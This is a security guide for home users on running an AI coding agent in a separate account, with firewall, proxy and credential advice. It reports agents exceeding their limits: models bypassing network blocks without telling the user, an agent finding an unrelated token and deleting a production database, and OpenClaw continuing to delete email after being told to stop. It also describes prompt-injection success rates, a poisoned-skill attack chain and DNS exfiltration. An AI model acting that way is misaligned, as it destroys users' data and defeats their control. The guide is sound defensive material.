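AI laboratories publish test results for step 3 in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes tests in which the model operated a web browser. Without safeguards, 3.70% of injections succeeded when the model reasoned at length before acting, and 4.30% when it didn't. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 31.5% and 17.8%.

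According to a VentureBeat article on the Opus 4.8 card, this test covers 129 simulated environments, and Anthropic measures both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeds. The 31.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and it fell to 0.5% with Anthropic's safeguards on.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios. That result presumably includes the safeguards, since some attacks succeeded without them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covered.

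These percentages are shares of deliberate attacks, so they don't mean that one web page in 27 will take over an agent. They also depend heavily on three things:

- **The number of attempts.** An attacker can put different injections on many pages. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports.
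- **What the agent operates.** According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against the older Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Graphical computer use was also where most of the remaining weakness of a newer, cheaper model lay, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).
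- **The model.** Gray Swan later published its own comparison, which didn't rely on the developers' tests. Within 15 attacks, the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gave in 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which means that people can download it and run it themselves. Such models generally did worse.

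A score of zero also depends on how good the attacks in the test were. In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained a model to find new attacks. The company had already acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

The best models now resist most prompt injections, a large improvement within a year. Maria should still assume that an agent reading web pages every day will eventually follow an injected instruction, and decide in advance what it could then send and where.

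### Firewall rules for one account

The firewalls built into Linux, macOS and Windows can block connections from one account without affecting the others, because the kernel can identify which account each program runs under. OpenAI blocks Codex's offline account this way. Only an administrator can change the rules, so an agent in a standard account can't remove them.

On Linux, the firewall is called nftables. Maria creates a table of rules, adds a list for outgoing traffic, and puts one rule in it:

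`sudo nft add table inet agentnet`

`sudo nft 'add chain inet agentnet out { type filter hook output priority 0 ; policy accept ; }'`

`sudo nft 'add rule inet agentnet out meta skuid agent oifname != "lo" reject'`

In the last command, `skuid agent` selects connections that belong to the agent account. The part with `"lo"` exempts connections that stay inside the computer. The rule disappears at the next restart unless she saves it in the firewall's start-up settings.

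On a Mac, the firewall switch in System Settings is no use for this, because it deals with incoming connections. macOS also includes a packet filter called pf, which reads its rules from `/etc/pf.conf`. The equivalent rule is:

`block out quick on ! lo0 proto { tcp, udp } all user agent`

She loads it with `sudo pfctl -e -f /etc/pf.conf`. She should check it after each system update, since an update may replace the file.

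On Windows, she opens PowerShell as an administrator and runs:

`New-NetFirewallRule -DisplayName "Block agent" -Direction Outbound -Action Block -LocalUser "D:(A;;CC;;;$((Get-LocalUser agent).SID))"`

The text in the last pair of quotation marks is a small access control list that contains the agent account's security identifier.

These rules have a gap that account rules can't fully close. They match the account that makes the connection, and some system services make connections for other programs. The most important of these services looks up the numeric address behind a website's name. A malicious program in the agent account could request a lookup of `secret-text.attacker.example`. The service would send the request under its own account, and the request would reach the attacker's server, which handles all names ending in `attacker.example`. A name can hold only about 250 characters,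 so stealing a photo collection this way would be slow, but one or two lookups are enough for a password or a token.

### Why an instruction is not enough

Maria could tell the agent not to contact other websites. This takes almost no effort and probably helps, but models sometimes fail to follow such instructions even when no attacker is involved.

In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored in internal use, Opus 5 or an earlier version of it tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions to finish a job. In one case, the model fetched a website with `curl`, a command for downloading web pages, although its instructions clearly prohibited this, and it didn't tell the user. In several evaluations, it tried to get past a network block by using copies of the blocked websites at other addresses.

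Anthropic later tested this tendency in an evaluation called Siren, described in Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Six Claude models got routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where using something outside the permitted area would have made each task easier. Claude Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8% of scenarios, while the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced the attempts. The tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and the rates don't show how often this happens in everyday use. They suggest that newer models are much better behaved, but Anthropic still tells its customers that a model's behaviour isn't a security control.

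### Blocking everything or allowing a few sites

Blocking all network access from the agent account is the simplest rule and the hardest to get around. But it would also stop Maria's agent from working, because the harness runs in that account and has to reach the model over the network. Codex avoids this problem by keeping the harness in the user's account and running only the commands in the blocked account. A complete block also works if the model runs on Maria's own computer.

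Otherwise she needs a list of permitted sites, and a firewall is poorly suited to that. It filters by numeric address, but a site's address often changes, and thousands of unrelated sites may share it. On Windows, a block rule also normally overrides an allow rule, so she can't block everything and then add exceptions.

The usual solution is a proxy that runs on the same computer under a different account. Squid is a free program that can do this. A request then works as follows:

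1. The firewall blocks all the agent account's connections except those inside the computer.
2. The agent's settings direct its web traffic to the proxy, for example with `HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:3128`.
3. A program in the agent account asks the proxy to connect it to a site by name.
4. The proxy compares the name with the list. If the name is there, it opens the connection under its own account, which the firewall doesn't block. If not, it refuses.

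Unlike in Codex's first Windows sandbox, a program that ignores this setting gets no connection at all, because the firewall closes the direct route.

Maria can test this from the agent account. `curl https://example.com` should fail because the site isn't on the list. The same command with `--noproxy '*'` and the address of a permitted site should also fail, because it bypasses the proxy. The agent should still answer.

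A list of allowed sites needs more attention than a block, because each new program or library the agent needs may come from another site. Maria will be tempted to add whatever makes the error go away. She can keep the list short by downloading things herself. For the choir website, she can download the repository from her main account and copy it into the project folder, so that the agent needs only the model provider's site. She could also save the orchestra's page for the agent. The saved page would still contain the hidden paragraph, but an ordinary upload to the attacker's address would fail.

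### What still gets through a permitted-site list

Even if the list of permitted addresses contains only the model provider's, a malicious program can send data there using the attacker's key instead of Maria's. Many providers let customers upload files. If the program uploads the singers' phone numbers with the attacker's key, the attacker can download them from their own account. VentureBeat mentions a case in which data from a user's folder left through Anthropic's permitted address.

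The proxy can't normally detect this. Encryption hides everything except the site's name, so a request with the attacker's key looks the same as one with Maria's. A more elaborate proxy can decrypt the requests, remove whatever key they contain and insert hers. This also keeps her key out of the agent account, but setting this up is a lot of work for a home user.

Other useful sites have the same weakness. GitHub is an obvious site to put on the list because so much software comes from there, but anyone can also create a repository there and upload to it. Maria's read-only token doesn't prevent this, because the malicious program can use its own token. Cloud storage services, sites for publishing software packages and anything with a public comment form are similar. As Exame explains, permission to connect covers the whole site, not just the operation the user had in mind.

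Some agents also have a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers. Its requests to websites don't start on Maria's computer, so neither her firewall nor her proxy can block them. She has to turn the tool off in the agent's settings.

A permitted-site list is still worth having if the agent handles anything confidential. It stops the simplest injections, as well as simple malware like the video converter described earlier, which sends data to the attacker's own server. An attacker who expects a list can prepare a way around it, so the list doesn't make it safe to put secrets in the project folder.

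### Harm through valid credentials

An online service doesn't check which local account a request comes from. When a program asks GitHub to delete a repository, GitHub checks whether the token sent with the request permits this. The request has the same effect from Maria's account, the agent account or a computer in another country. If she gives the agent a token that can manage her mail, the agent can delete her messages without opening any files on her disk. If she gives it a token that can change her website, the agent, or whoever controls it, can publish anything there.

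Microsoft describes how an attacker could exploit this through a poisoned skill (add-on) for OpenClaw:

1. **Distribution.** The attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and promotes it in online communities. It may look like a useful tool.
2. **Installation.** A person or the agent itself installs the skill because it seems to suit a task. If the settings are permissive, nobody has to approve this.
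3. **Access to the agent's data.** The skill looks for tokens, saved logins, settings and records of conversations. It may also change the task files or schedules that the agent will follow later.
4. **Use of the credentials.** The attacker uses the tokens to act through the online services' normal interfaces. This often looks like the agent's legitimate work.
5. **Persistence.** The attacker makes lasting changes, such as a scheduled task, a tool that stays approved, or a new OAuth consent. OAuth is the system behind web pages that ask "Allow this app to access your account?", and a consent gives an app continuing access.

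This scenario is hypothetical. Microsoft calls it plausible and cites public reports of malicious skills in registries, including some that were undisguised malware.

A separate account does little against this attack, because none of the steps requires administrator rights or access to Maria's home folder. The tokens are in the agent's own home folder because the agent needs them there. A permitted-site list may stop the skill from sending them out, but an attacker who has the tokens can carry out step 4 from another computer, where Maria's firewall has no effect. Deleting the agent account doesn't fully undo step 5, because the online service stores the OAuth consent.

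### Limits to set at the service

Maria can limit these actions only at the services. Approval prompts in the agent program don't help once a malicious program has the token, because that program can contact the service directly. The service has to require the approval, and she has to give it somewhere the agent can't, such as on her phone or in the browser in her main account.

- **Code and websites.** GitHub can require a second person to approve each change to the main branch. If the agent uses its own GitHub login, it can propose changes, and Maria can approve them from hers. The agent's login must not have administrative rights over the repository, or it could remove the requirement. For private repositories, GitHub offers this only on paid plans.
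- **Mail.** Permissions differ between providers. Microsoft has a permission that lets a program write drafts but not send them, while Gmail's permission to write drafts also covers sending. Microsoft's version also lets the program delete messages. If the agent only has to process certain messages, Maria can forward them to a new mailbox that contains nothing else.
- **Cloud storage.** A login that can only view one shared folder can't delete anything. If the agent has to edit files there, she should check that it can't also empty the trash or erase older versions.
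- **Payments.** A spending limit is useful only if the agent can't raise it. The bank or shop should ask for confirmation on her phone.
- **New app permissions.** Microsoft advises employers to require an administrator's consent before an app gets powerful permissions. At home, Maria can look through the list of connected apps that most large services show in their security settings.

Short-lived tokens are less useful if the agent also holds a credential that can request new ones, because a thief can steal that credential instead. If Maria suspects a theft, she should therefore cancel every credential on her list for the agent and remove any connected app she doesn't recognise.

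## How can harm still reach the main account?

File permissions keep the agent account out of Maria's files, but harm can still reach her account if she runs something the agent wrote, if a program running under her account accepts the agent's requests, or if a flaw in the operating system gives the agent account administrator rights.

### Running what the agent wrote

A program runs with the rights of the account that starts it, no matter who wrote it. If the agent writes a script to build the choir website and Maria runs it from her main account, the script can read her thesis, copy her browser data and delete her photos.

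Most people would hesitate to run a script from a stranger, but some files run code without looking like programs:

- Build settings tell a program how to turn source files into a finished website, and they can usually start other programs along the way.
- A list of dependencies names the packages that a project downloads. One changed line can bring in a new package, and some packages run code during installation.
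- Editor settings in the project folder can define tasks for a code editor to run.
- Office documents can contain macros, which are small programs.

Windows and Office may not show their usual warnings either. Browsers and mail programs on Windows attach a "Mark of the Web" to files from the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026), Windows and Office can then warn the user, open the file read-only or block it. A spreadsheet the agent created on the same computer normally lacks this mark. Maria can ask for `.xlsx` and `.docx` files, which can't contain macros, and leave macros off in anything else.

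The most dependable remedy is to run the agent's work in the agent account, because Maria then doesn't have to spot anything harmful herself. She can build the choir website there and preview it in her own browser. Web pages can contain scripts, but the browser doesn't let them read her files. If the agent writes a script to rename 3,000 photos, she can run it on copies in the agent account and then copy the renamed photos back.

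On some systems, a program in the agent account can insert keystrokes into a terminal window it shares with the user, and the keystrokes may take effect when she returns to her own account. She should therefore use a separate terminal window for the agent account and close it afterwards.

Reviewing changes is the next best remedy. After fetching the agent's work, she can list the changed files with `git diff --stat HEAD...FETCH_HEAD`. If she asked for new concert dates and the list includes the build settings, she should find out why before going further. The list shows changes to unexpected files, but a harmful line in a long script is easy to miss, even for a programmer.

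In a shared folder, it also helps to keep configuration files read-only for the agent, as Codex does with `.git` and two other folders. Making only the files read-only isn't enough on Linux and macOS, because the agent could still delete a protected file and replace it. It is better to let the agent read the whole project folder but write only to content subfolders, such as `pages` and `images`. On Linux, Maria can run `find /srv/project -writable` in the agent account to list everything in the project that the agent can change.

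Some editors have their own protection. Visual Studio Code, a widely used one, asks whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in a folder. If Maria says no, it opens the folder in a restricted mode that doesn't run tasks. If she says yes, it saves that answer, so a folder she trusted before the agent started work stays trusted after the agent changes it.

### Why Git refuses another account's repository

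Until 2022, Git didn't check who owned a repository before following settings in it that can start other programs. Mageia's *Updated git packages fix security vulnerability* (2022), a notice from a Linux distribution, warned that a user could run another user's commands just by opening a folder in an editor, even without knowing that it contained a repository. Moving into the folder in a terminal could have the same effect if the terminal was set up to display Git's status.

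Git's developers pointed out that on Windows, one user could leave a repository directly on `C:\`, where others might enter it by accident. *Git security fixes released*, a news item from April 2022, reported that Linux computers with several users were also vulnerable.

Git 2.35.2, released that month, introduced the ownership check mentioned earlier, which looks at the repository's top folder. If another account owns that folder, Git ignores the repository's settings and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, and stops with the message "detected dubious ownership". Atlassian's *Git command returns fatal error* shows that the message includes a ready-made command that adds an exception for the folder. Git allows exceptions because people sometimes share a repository on purpose, and only one of them can own its top folder.

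Maria shouldn't run that command in her main account for a repository that the agent can change, because Git would read the agent's settings and might start programs with her rights. If she enters `*` instead of a folder, she switches off the check for every repository on the computer, including any she doesn't know about in `/tmp` or on a borrowed USB stick. She can list her exceptions with `git config --global --get-all safe.directory`. A repository can't add itself to the list, because Git accepts exceptions only from settings outside the repository.

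With separate copies, she doesn't need an exception, because the fetch command given earlier reads the agent's repository under the agent account.

The check leaves two gaps that are easy to close:

- When someone runs Git through `sudo`, it accepts repositories that belong to that person as well as to root. If Maria owns a repository that the agent can write to, `sudo git` could therefore run the agent's commands as root. She should never use `sudo` with Git there.
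- Files that she merges into her own copy belong to her, so the ownership check can't help if they include a second repository. `git config --global safe.bareRepository explicit` covers this case. Git recommends it for people who don't use "bare" repositories, the kind without a working copy of the files.

### Services that accept requests from any account

Many programs, called services, accept requests over a network connection, even when only programs on the same computer use them. The kernel doesn't apply file permissions to the connection, so unless the service checks who sent a request, the agent account can use it as freely as Maria can. The service carries out requests with the rights of the account it runs under.

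The firewall rules in the previous section don't prevent this, since they leave connections inside the computer open.

| Service | What another local account may be able to do | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database | Read, change or delete the data. An administrator login to the database often gives access to files too | A separate login for each user, with a password and few rights |
| Development server, which previews a website | Read unpublished pages and other files that the server offers | Run it in the agent account, and stop it after use |
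| Notebook server, such as Jupyter | Run code under the account that started it | Keep the access token that Jupyter requires by default |
| Browser control port, which lets programs operate a browser | Use every site where that browser is logged in | Open it only for an empty profile, and close that browser after use |

Passwords are the simplest remedy, provided the agent account can't read the file that holds them. Some services can instead check which account is connecting. PostgreSQL, a common database, has a setting called `peer` that gets the account's name from the kernel and accepts only the matching database user. This works on Linux and macOS. Another setting, `trust`, lets any local account in without a password, and some installers choose it for convenience. Maria can look for `trust` in PostgreSQL's settings file, `pg_hba.conf`.

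To see what is running, she can list the services that are waiting for connections:

- Linux: `sudo ss -ltnp`
- macOS: `sudo lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN`
- Windows, in a Command Prompt with administrator rights: `netstat -abno`, where the relevant lines say LISTENING

A service with an address of `127.0.0.1` or `[::1]` accepts connections only from the same computer. This doesn't keep out other accounts on that computer, although people often assume the service is private.

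She should shut down anything she no longer needs, such as the database from a finished project. On Linux, she can also limit the agent to the services it uses. This rule goes into the firewall table from the previous section:

`sudo nft 'add rule inet agentnet out meta skuid agent oifname "lo" ct state new tcp dport != { 3128, 8080 } reject'`

The rule lets the agent connect inside the computer only to the proxy on port 3128 and the website preview on port 8080. Some services can also accept requests through a special file rather than a numbered port. The rule doesn't cover those requests, so the files' permissions and the services' passwords still matter.

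### Copy Fail

Good settings don't help if a kernel flaw lets a standard account become root. A recent example is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which affected most Linux distributions released since 2017, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Its severity is rated high, at 7.8 out of 10. The score isn't higher partly because an attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer, but a malicious program running in the agent account already meets that condition.

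| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 23 | Taeyang Lee, of the security company Theori, reports the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team |
| April 1 | Kernel developers add a repair to the main version of Linux |
| April 29 | The flaw becomes public, and working attack code follows within 24 hours |
| April 30 | UCLA passes on reports of attacks |
| May 1 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use |
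| May 19 | Ubuntu issues a notice for kernels with the repair |

The CISA listing comes from Borecraft (2026), and the last date from Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026). Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* reports that Lee found the flaw partly with Xint Code, Theori's AI-assisted tool for searching software. By then the flaw had been in Linux for about nine years.

Even someone who installed every update immediately could have been exposed for a while, because some major distributions hadn't released a repaired kernel when the attack code appeared. In the meantime, Ubuntu released a temporary update that disabled the affected part of the kernel (Stanescu, 2026, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*). Ubuntu releases from 26.04 onwards weren't affected.

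Ubuntu normally installs security updates automatically within a day, but a new kernel takes effect only after a restart. If Maria leaves her computer on for weeks, she may still be running the old kernel. The command `uname -r` prints the version in use, which she can compare with the one in Ubuntu's notice.

Ubuntu also warned that the flaw might help a program escape from a container, so an agent in a container on the same kernel could have posed the same problem.

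### Similar flaws on Windows and macOS

Attackers used several privilege escalation flaws in Windows in 2026. CrowdStrike's *Exploited Zero-Day Vulnerability in Windows Ancillary Function Driver for WinSock* describes one from August that let an account with few rights gain those of SYSTEM, which can control the whole computer. In September, Microsoft repaired 973 flaws. Attackers were already using two of them, both privilege escalation flaws in Windows, according to Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026).

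Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 535 of the 1,093 flaws Microsoft fixed in November were privilege escalation flaws. The total includes flaws in Microsoft's other products as well as Windows. The only flaw that Microsoft knew attackers were using that month was in Outlook.

Updates don't protect against a flaw that Microsoft hasn't fixed yet. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) describes a series of flaws in fully updated Windows that a researcher published with sample attack code. The seventh appeared to give SYSTEM rights through Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program.

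Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) lists several flaws that could let an app gain root privileges, including one in CUPS, the printing service on every Mac. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-39875* (2026) shows that Apple also fixed the CUPS flaw in macOS 14 and 15. Apple didn't report attacks on any of the flaws fixed in that July update, according to Techlicious' *Apple patches bugs that let malicious apps take over your iPhone*.

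Apple's September updates closed over 200 more flaws, some of which gave root or kernel rights, according to Laurence's French news report *MÀJ de sécurité*. Macs with Intel processors can't run macOS 27, so their owners depend on Apple's updates for older versions. The latest security releases, from November 9, are macOS 27.2.1, 26.7.3 and 15.8.3, according to AppleInsider.ru's *Apple выпустила macOS 27.2.1, чтобы исправить старую ошибку в безопасности Mac*.

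### What AI skill at finding flaws changes

A year before its November release, Microsoft was repairing around 100 flaws a month. Krebs on Security reports that the company credits AI for much of the increase. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 specialised AI agents that found all 21 flaws testers had planted in a piece of software, with no false alarms. It also found 96% of the flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one Windows component, and all of those in another. These are Microsoft's own results, and some of the older flaws may have been in the underlying models' training data. But the monthly totals suggest that the system, or others like it, also finds previously unknown flaws.

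Dustin Childs, who tracks security threats at TrendAI, told Help Net Security that AI shortens the time it takes for someone to find these flaws in Windows. AI doesn't create the flaws. When Microsoft finds one first, its fix strengthens the boundary between accounts for everyone who installs it.

The separation between accounts probably gets weaker for people who put off updates. A published fix shows attackers roughly where the flaw was, and AI can help them turn that into an attack. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) says AI speeds up attacks as well as discovery, and advises installing security updates as soon as possible. Apple released nearly 30 fixes ahead of schedule in June for the same reason, according to *Apple Releases Security Updates Early Amid AI-Driven Security Risks*.

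So far, attackers seem to use very few of the flaws. According to figures from Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, quoted by Krebs on Security, about 95,000 entered the public catalogue in roughly the first ten months of 2026, and CISA had listed 217 of them (about one in 440) as exploited. Childs likewise thinks discovery is growing faster than exploitation.

The ratio is less reassuring than it looks because it falls whenever researchers find more flaws, even if the number of attacks stays the same, and because CISA can list only the attacks it knows about. Privilege escalation flaws also matter most here. An attacker usually has to get a program running on the computer before using one, and an agent that has installed something malicious has already done that step.

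Attacks could also come from the agent's own model. Microsoft says research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and capable models have already escaped weak isolation. A separate account provides fairly weak isolation if the operating system's kernel has a known flaw.

### Updates, fewer services and a second layer

Maria should let the computer install security updates automatically and should restart it when needed, ideally within a day or two. Her backup should run first, in case an update goes wrong. If a serious privilege escalation flaw becomes public before a fix is available, she can sign the agent out until one is installed, or at least keep it away from unfamiliar websites and new software.

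She can also remove programs she doesn't use. Printer utilities, VPN apps and automatic updaters often install services that run with administrator or root rights, and a flaw in any of them could have the same effect as a flaw in the operating system. However, most of the flawed components in Microsoft's and Apple's lists come with the system, and she can't remove them. Removing programs also doesn't help if she has given the agent account rights equivalent to an administrator's, for example by adding it to the `docker` group.

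A second layer of protection is most useful when it doesn't depend on the part that failed. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) advised people who run containers to deny untrusted programs access to the affected part of the kernel. Any sandbox that already denied this access would have blocked the attack before a fix existed. A virtual machine goes further because it has its own kernel, so an agent that exploited a flaw like Copy Fail would become root only inside the virtual machine.

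## Which reported accidents would it have prevented?

Whether a separate account would have helped in a real accident depends mostly on where the damage happened. File permissions protect the user's files outside the project folder. They do little for files inside it, which the agent has to be able to change, and they have no effect on online services. The table sorts six cases from 2025 and 2026 this way. It assumes a standard account that can open one project folder and none of the user's other files.

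| Case | Where the harm happened | Effect of a separate account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code deletes a Mac user's home folder (December 2025) | Outside the project folder | Prevented |
| Google's Antigravity deletes a whole drive (2025) | Outside the project folder | Prevented, if the drive was closed to the agent account |
| Claude deletes a law professor's syllabus and notes (2026) | Inside the project folder | Unaffected, unless the agent worked on copies |
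| Malicious Nx packages steal credentials (August 2025) | Outside the project folder, then online | Reduced if the package ran in the agent account, otherwise unaffected |
| A Cursor agent deletes a company's database (April 2026) | Online service | Unaffected |
| OpenClaw deletes a user's email (February 2026) | Online service | Unaffected |

None of the reports mentions a separate account, so the agents presumably had all the rights of the people using them.

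### Deletions outside the project folder

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository. Claude later found the cause of the damage in the log, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, republished it:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without confirmation. The first three folders listed in the command were part of the project, but `~/` stands for the home folder of whichever account runs it. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the user lost documents, family photos and the Mac's saved passwords. None of this could be recovered because the drive had already erased the freed space.

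In an agent account, the command would still have run, but `~/` would have pointed to `/Users/agent`. The agent would have deleted its own settings and model login, along with any work in its home folder that the user hadn't fetched yet. If it had used the full path to the user's home folder, macOS would have blocked it from deleting the private files there.

An accident from October 2025 supports this verdict, because permissions stopped part of the damage. Mike Wolak, a developer, reported that Claude Code had started deleting everything from the top folder of his Ubuntu system. He hadn't turned off approval prompts, but they didn't prevent the deletion. Docker writes that the log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, which the account had no right to delete, while every file that belonged to the user was gone. Running the agent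 under a separate account would have protected Wolak's own files too.

(Wolak was running Ubuntu inside Windows, using a feature called WSL. A separate Linux account there protects only the Linux files. By default, every Linux account in WSL can open the Windows drives with the rights of the Windows user who started it.)

Some tasks need more access than a separate account should have. In August 2026, another Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* explains that the agent decided it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to delete it, but deleted the user's profile folder instead. An agent account without access to that folder couldn't have deleted it, but couldn't have backed it up either. Read-only access would have allowed the backup and blocked the deletion,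 but would also have exposed every private file to the agent. An ordinary backup program is a better choice for this job.

A separate account would probably have prevented only part of Sebastien Guillemot's loss, also in August 2026. He had asked Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files his agents kept leaving behind. While testing the script, Claude deleted 700 GB of his data, including a week's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. A separate account would have protected the files that only he used, but he works with agents a great deal, so some of that week's work may have been in folders they needed to change.

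### The drive that Windows may leave open

In late 2025, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece reported that Antigravity, Google's programming tool with a built-in agent, had erased his D: drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) is based partly on contact with the man, who asked to be called Tassos M.

The user wanted the agent to delete temporary files. It ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the drive without asking for confirmation or using the Recycle Bin. Notebookcheck reports that only his current project folder survived. His attempts to recover the files largely failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*.

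A correctly restricted account would have prevented this, but the default settings might not have been enough. Windows often lets every account change files on a second drive, much as it does with new folders on `C:\`. If D: was open like this, an agent account with default settings would have deleted nearly as much as the main account did. Someone in his position should block the agent account's access to the drive before using the account. The acceptance test's check of attached drives would show whether this is necessary.

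### The lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, the agent told him it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a set of class notes from 2023. He got the files back from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

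A separate account does not prevent this kind of mistake if the user gives the agent write access to the original files, because that access also lets the agent empty them.

If Baude had copied the notes into a project folder and kept the originals in his main account, the agent would have deleted only the copies. Copying would have been the main protection, but the separate account would have made it reliable. An agent in the main account can still reach the originals, as Claude did in an accident in September 2026. A developer had told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The copied folders contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent followed the junctions while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 live files. It also destroyed the project's Git history. If the agent had run in an account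 that could only read the live files, Windows would have blocked the deletions.

File permissions also can't enforce every instruction. Docker describes how Nick Davidov, an investor, let Anthropic's Claude Cowork tidy his wife's desktop in early 2026. He allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. An agent account with the usual access to a shared folder can delete the photos in it as well as the temporary files. Davidov recovered the photos from iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

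### Credentials stolen through Nx

Nx is a tool that programmers use to manage large projects. In August 2025, an attacker stole a token for publishing it and released malicious versions. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* describes an attack that worked roughly like this:

1. A developer's computer downloaded one of the malicious versions and ran its code.
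2. The code used AI tools that were already on the computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to search the disk for sensitive data.
3. It created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded what it had found.

The malware, rather than a user, gave the AI tools their instructions, and the tools carried them out with the rights of whoever had run Nx. Researchers confirmed that over 2,000 different secrets leaked in the first phase, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*.

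If an agent had installed Nx in its own account, the malware would have done less harm. It could have taken the model login and any tokens there, but not SSH keys in the developer's private folders. A read-only GitHub token would also have stopped the malware from creating the public repository, though an attacker could have sent the data elsewhere.

Many victims got the malware another way. kfchou, in *s1ngularity*, notes that the Nx add-on for Visual Studio Code downloaded the latest version of Nx when it checked for updates. Running the agent in a separate account would not have protected someone who ran the editor in their main one. The malware might not have found an AI tool in the main account, but the packages' own code scanned the disk and collected credentials, according to an alert quoted in *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*.

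### Deletions in online services

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent, which was part of the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

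The agent was doing a routine job in a test version of the service when a credential didn't work. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched the code for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created that token to manage domain names. heise's *AI agent deletes data* quotes him as saying that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the company's latest remaining backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data.

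A separate account would not have prevented this accident, because the agent found the token among the code it had to read for its work. If the token had been in a private folder in the developer's main account, the agent couldn't have read it from a separate account. Keeping secrets out of the project folder would have prevented the accident, and so would using a token that could manage only domain names.

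In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account in Willison (2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to keep going, and it lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop.

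IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes how the director had to run to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her email. A separate account wouldn't have saved the messages, because the mail service had accepted the agent's credential. It would have made the agent easier to stop, since `sudo pkill -KILL -u agent` ends every process in the agent's account at once, but she would still have needed access to the computer. A login that could read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss.

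The best-known database deletion isn't in the table because no account on the user's computer was involved. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had built his app entirely on Replit's online platform and kept the database there, according to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit recovered the data.

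### How much these cases prove

The table doesn't show what share of accidents a separate account prevents. News sites pick dramatic cases, and people whose agents lose a few unimportant files rarely tell a reporter. Theft is probably underrepresented, because the victim may never notice it. Accidents that a separate account prevented are even harder to find, because they leave only an error message.

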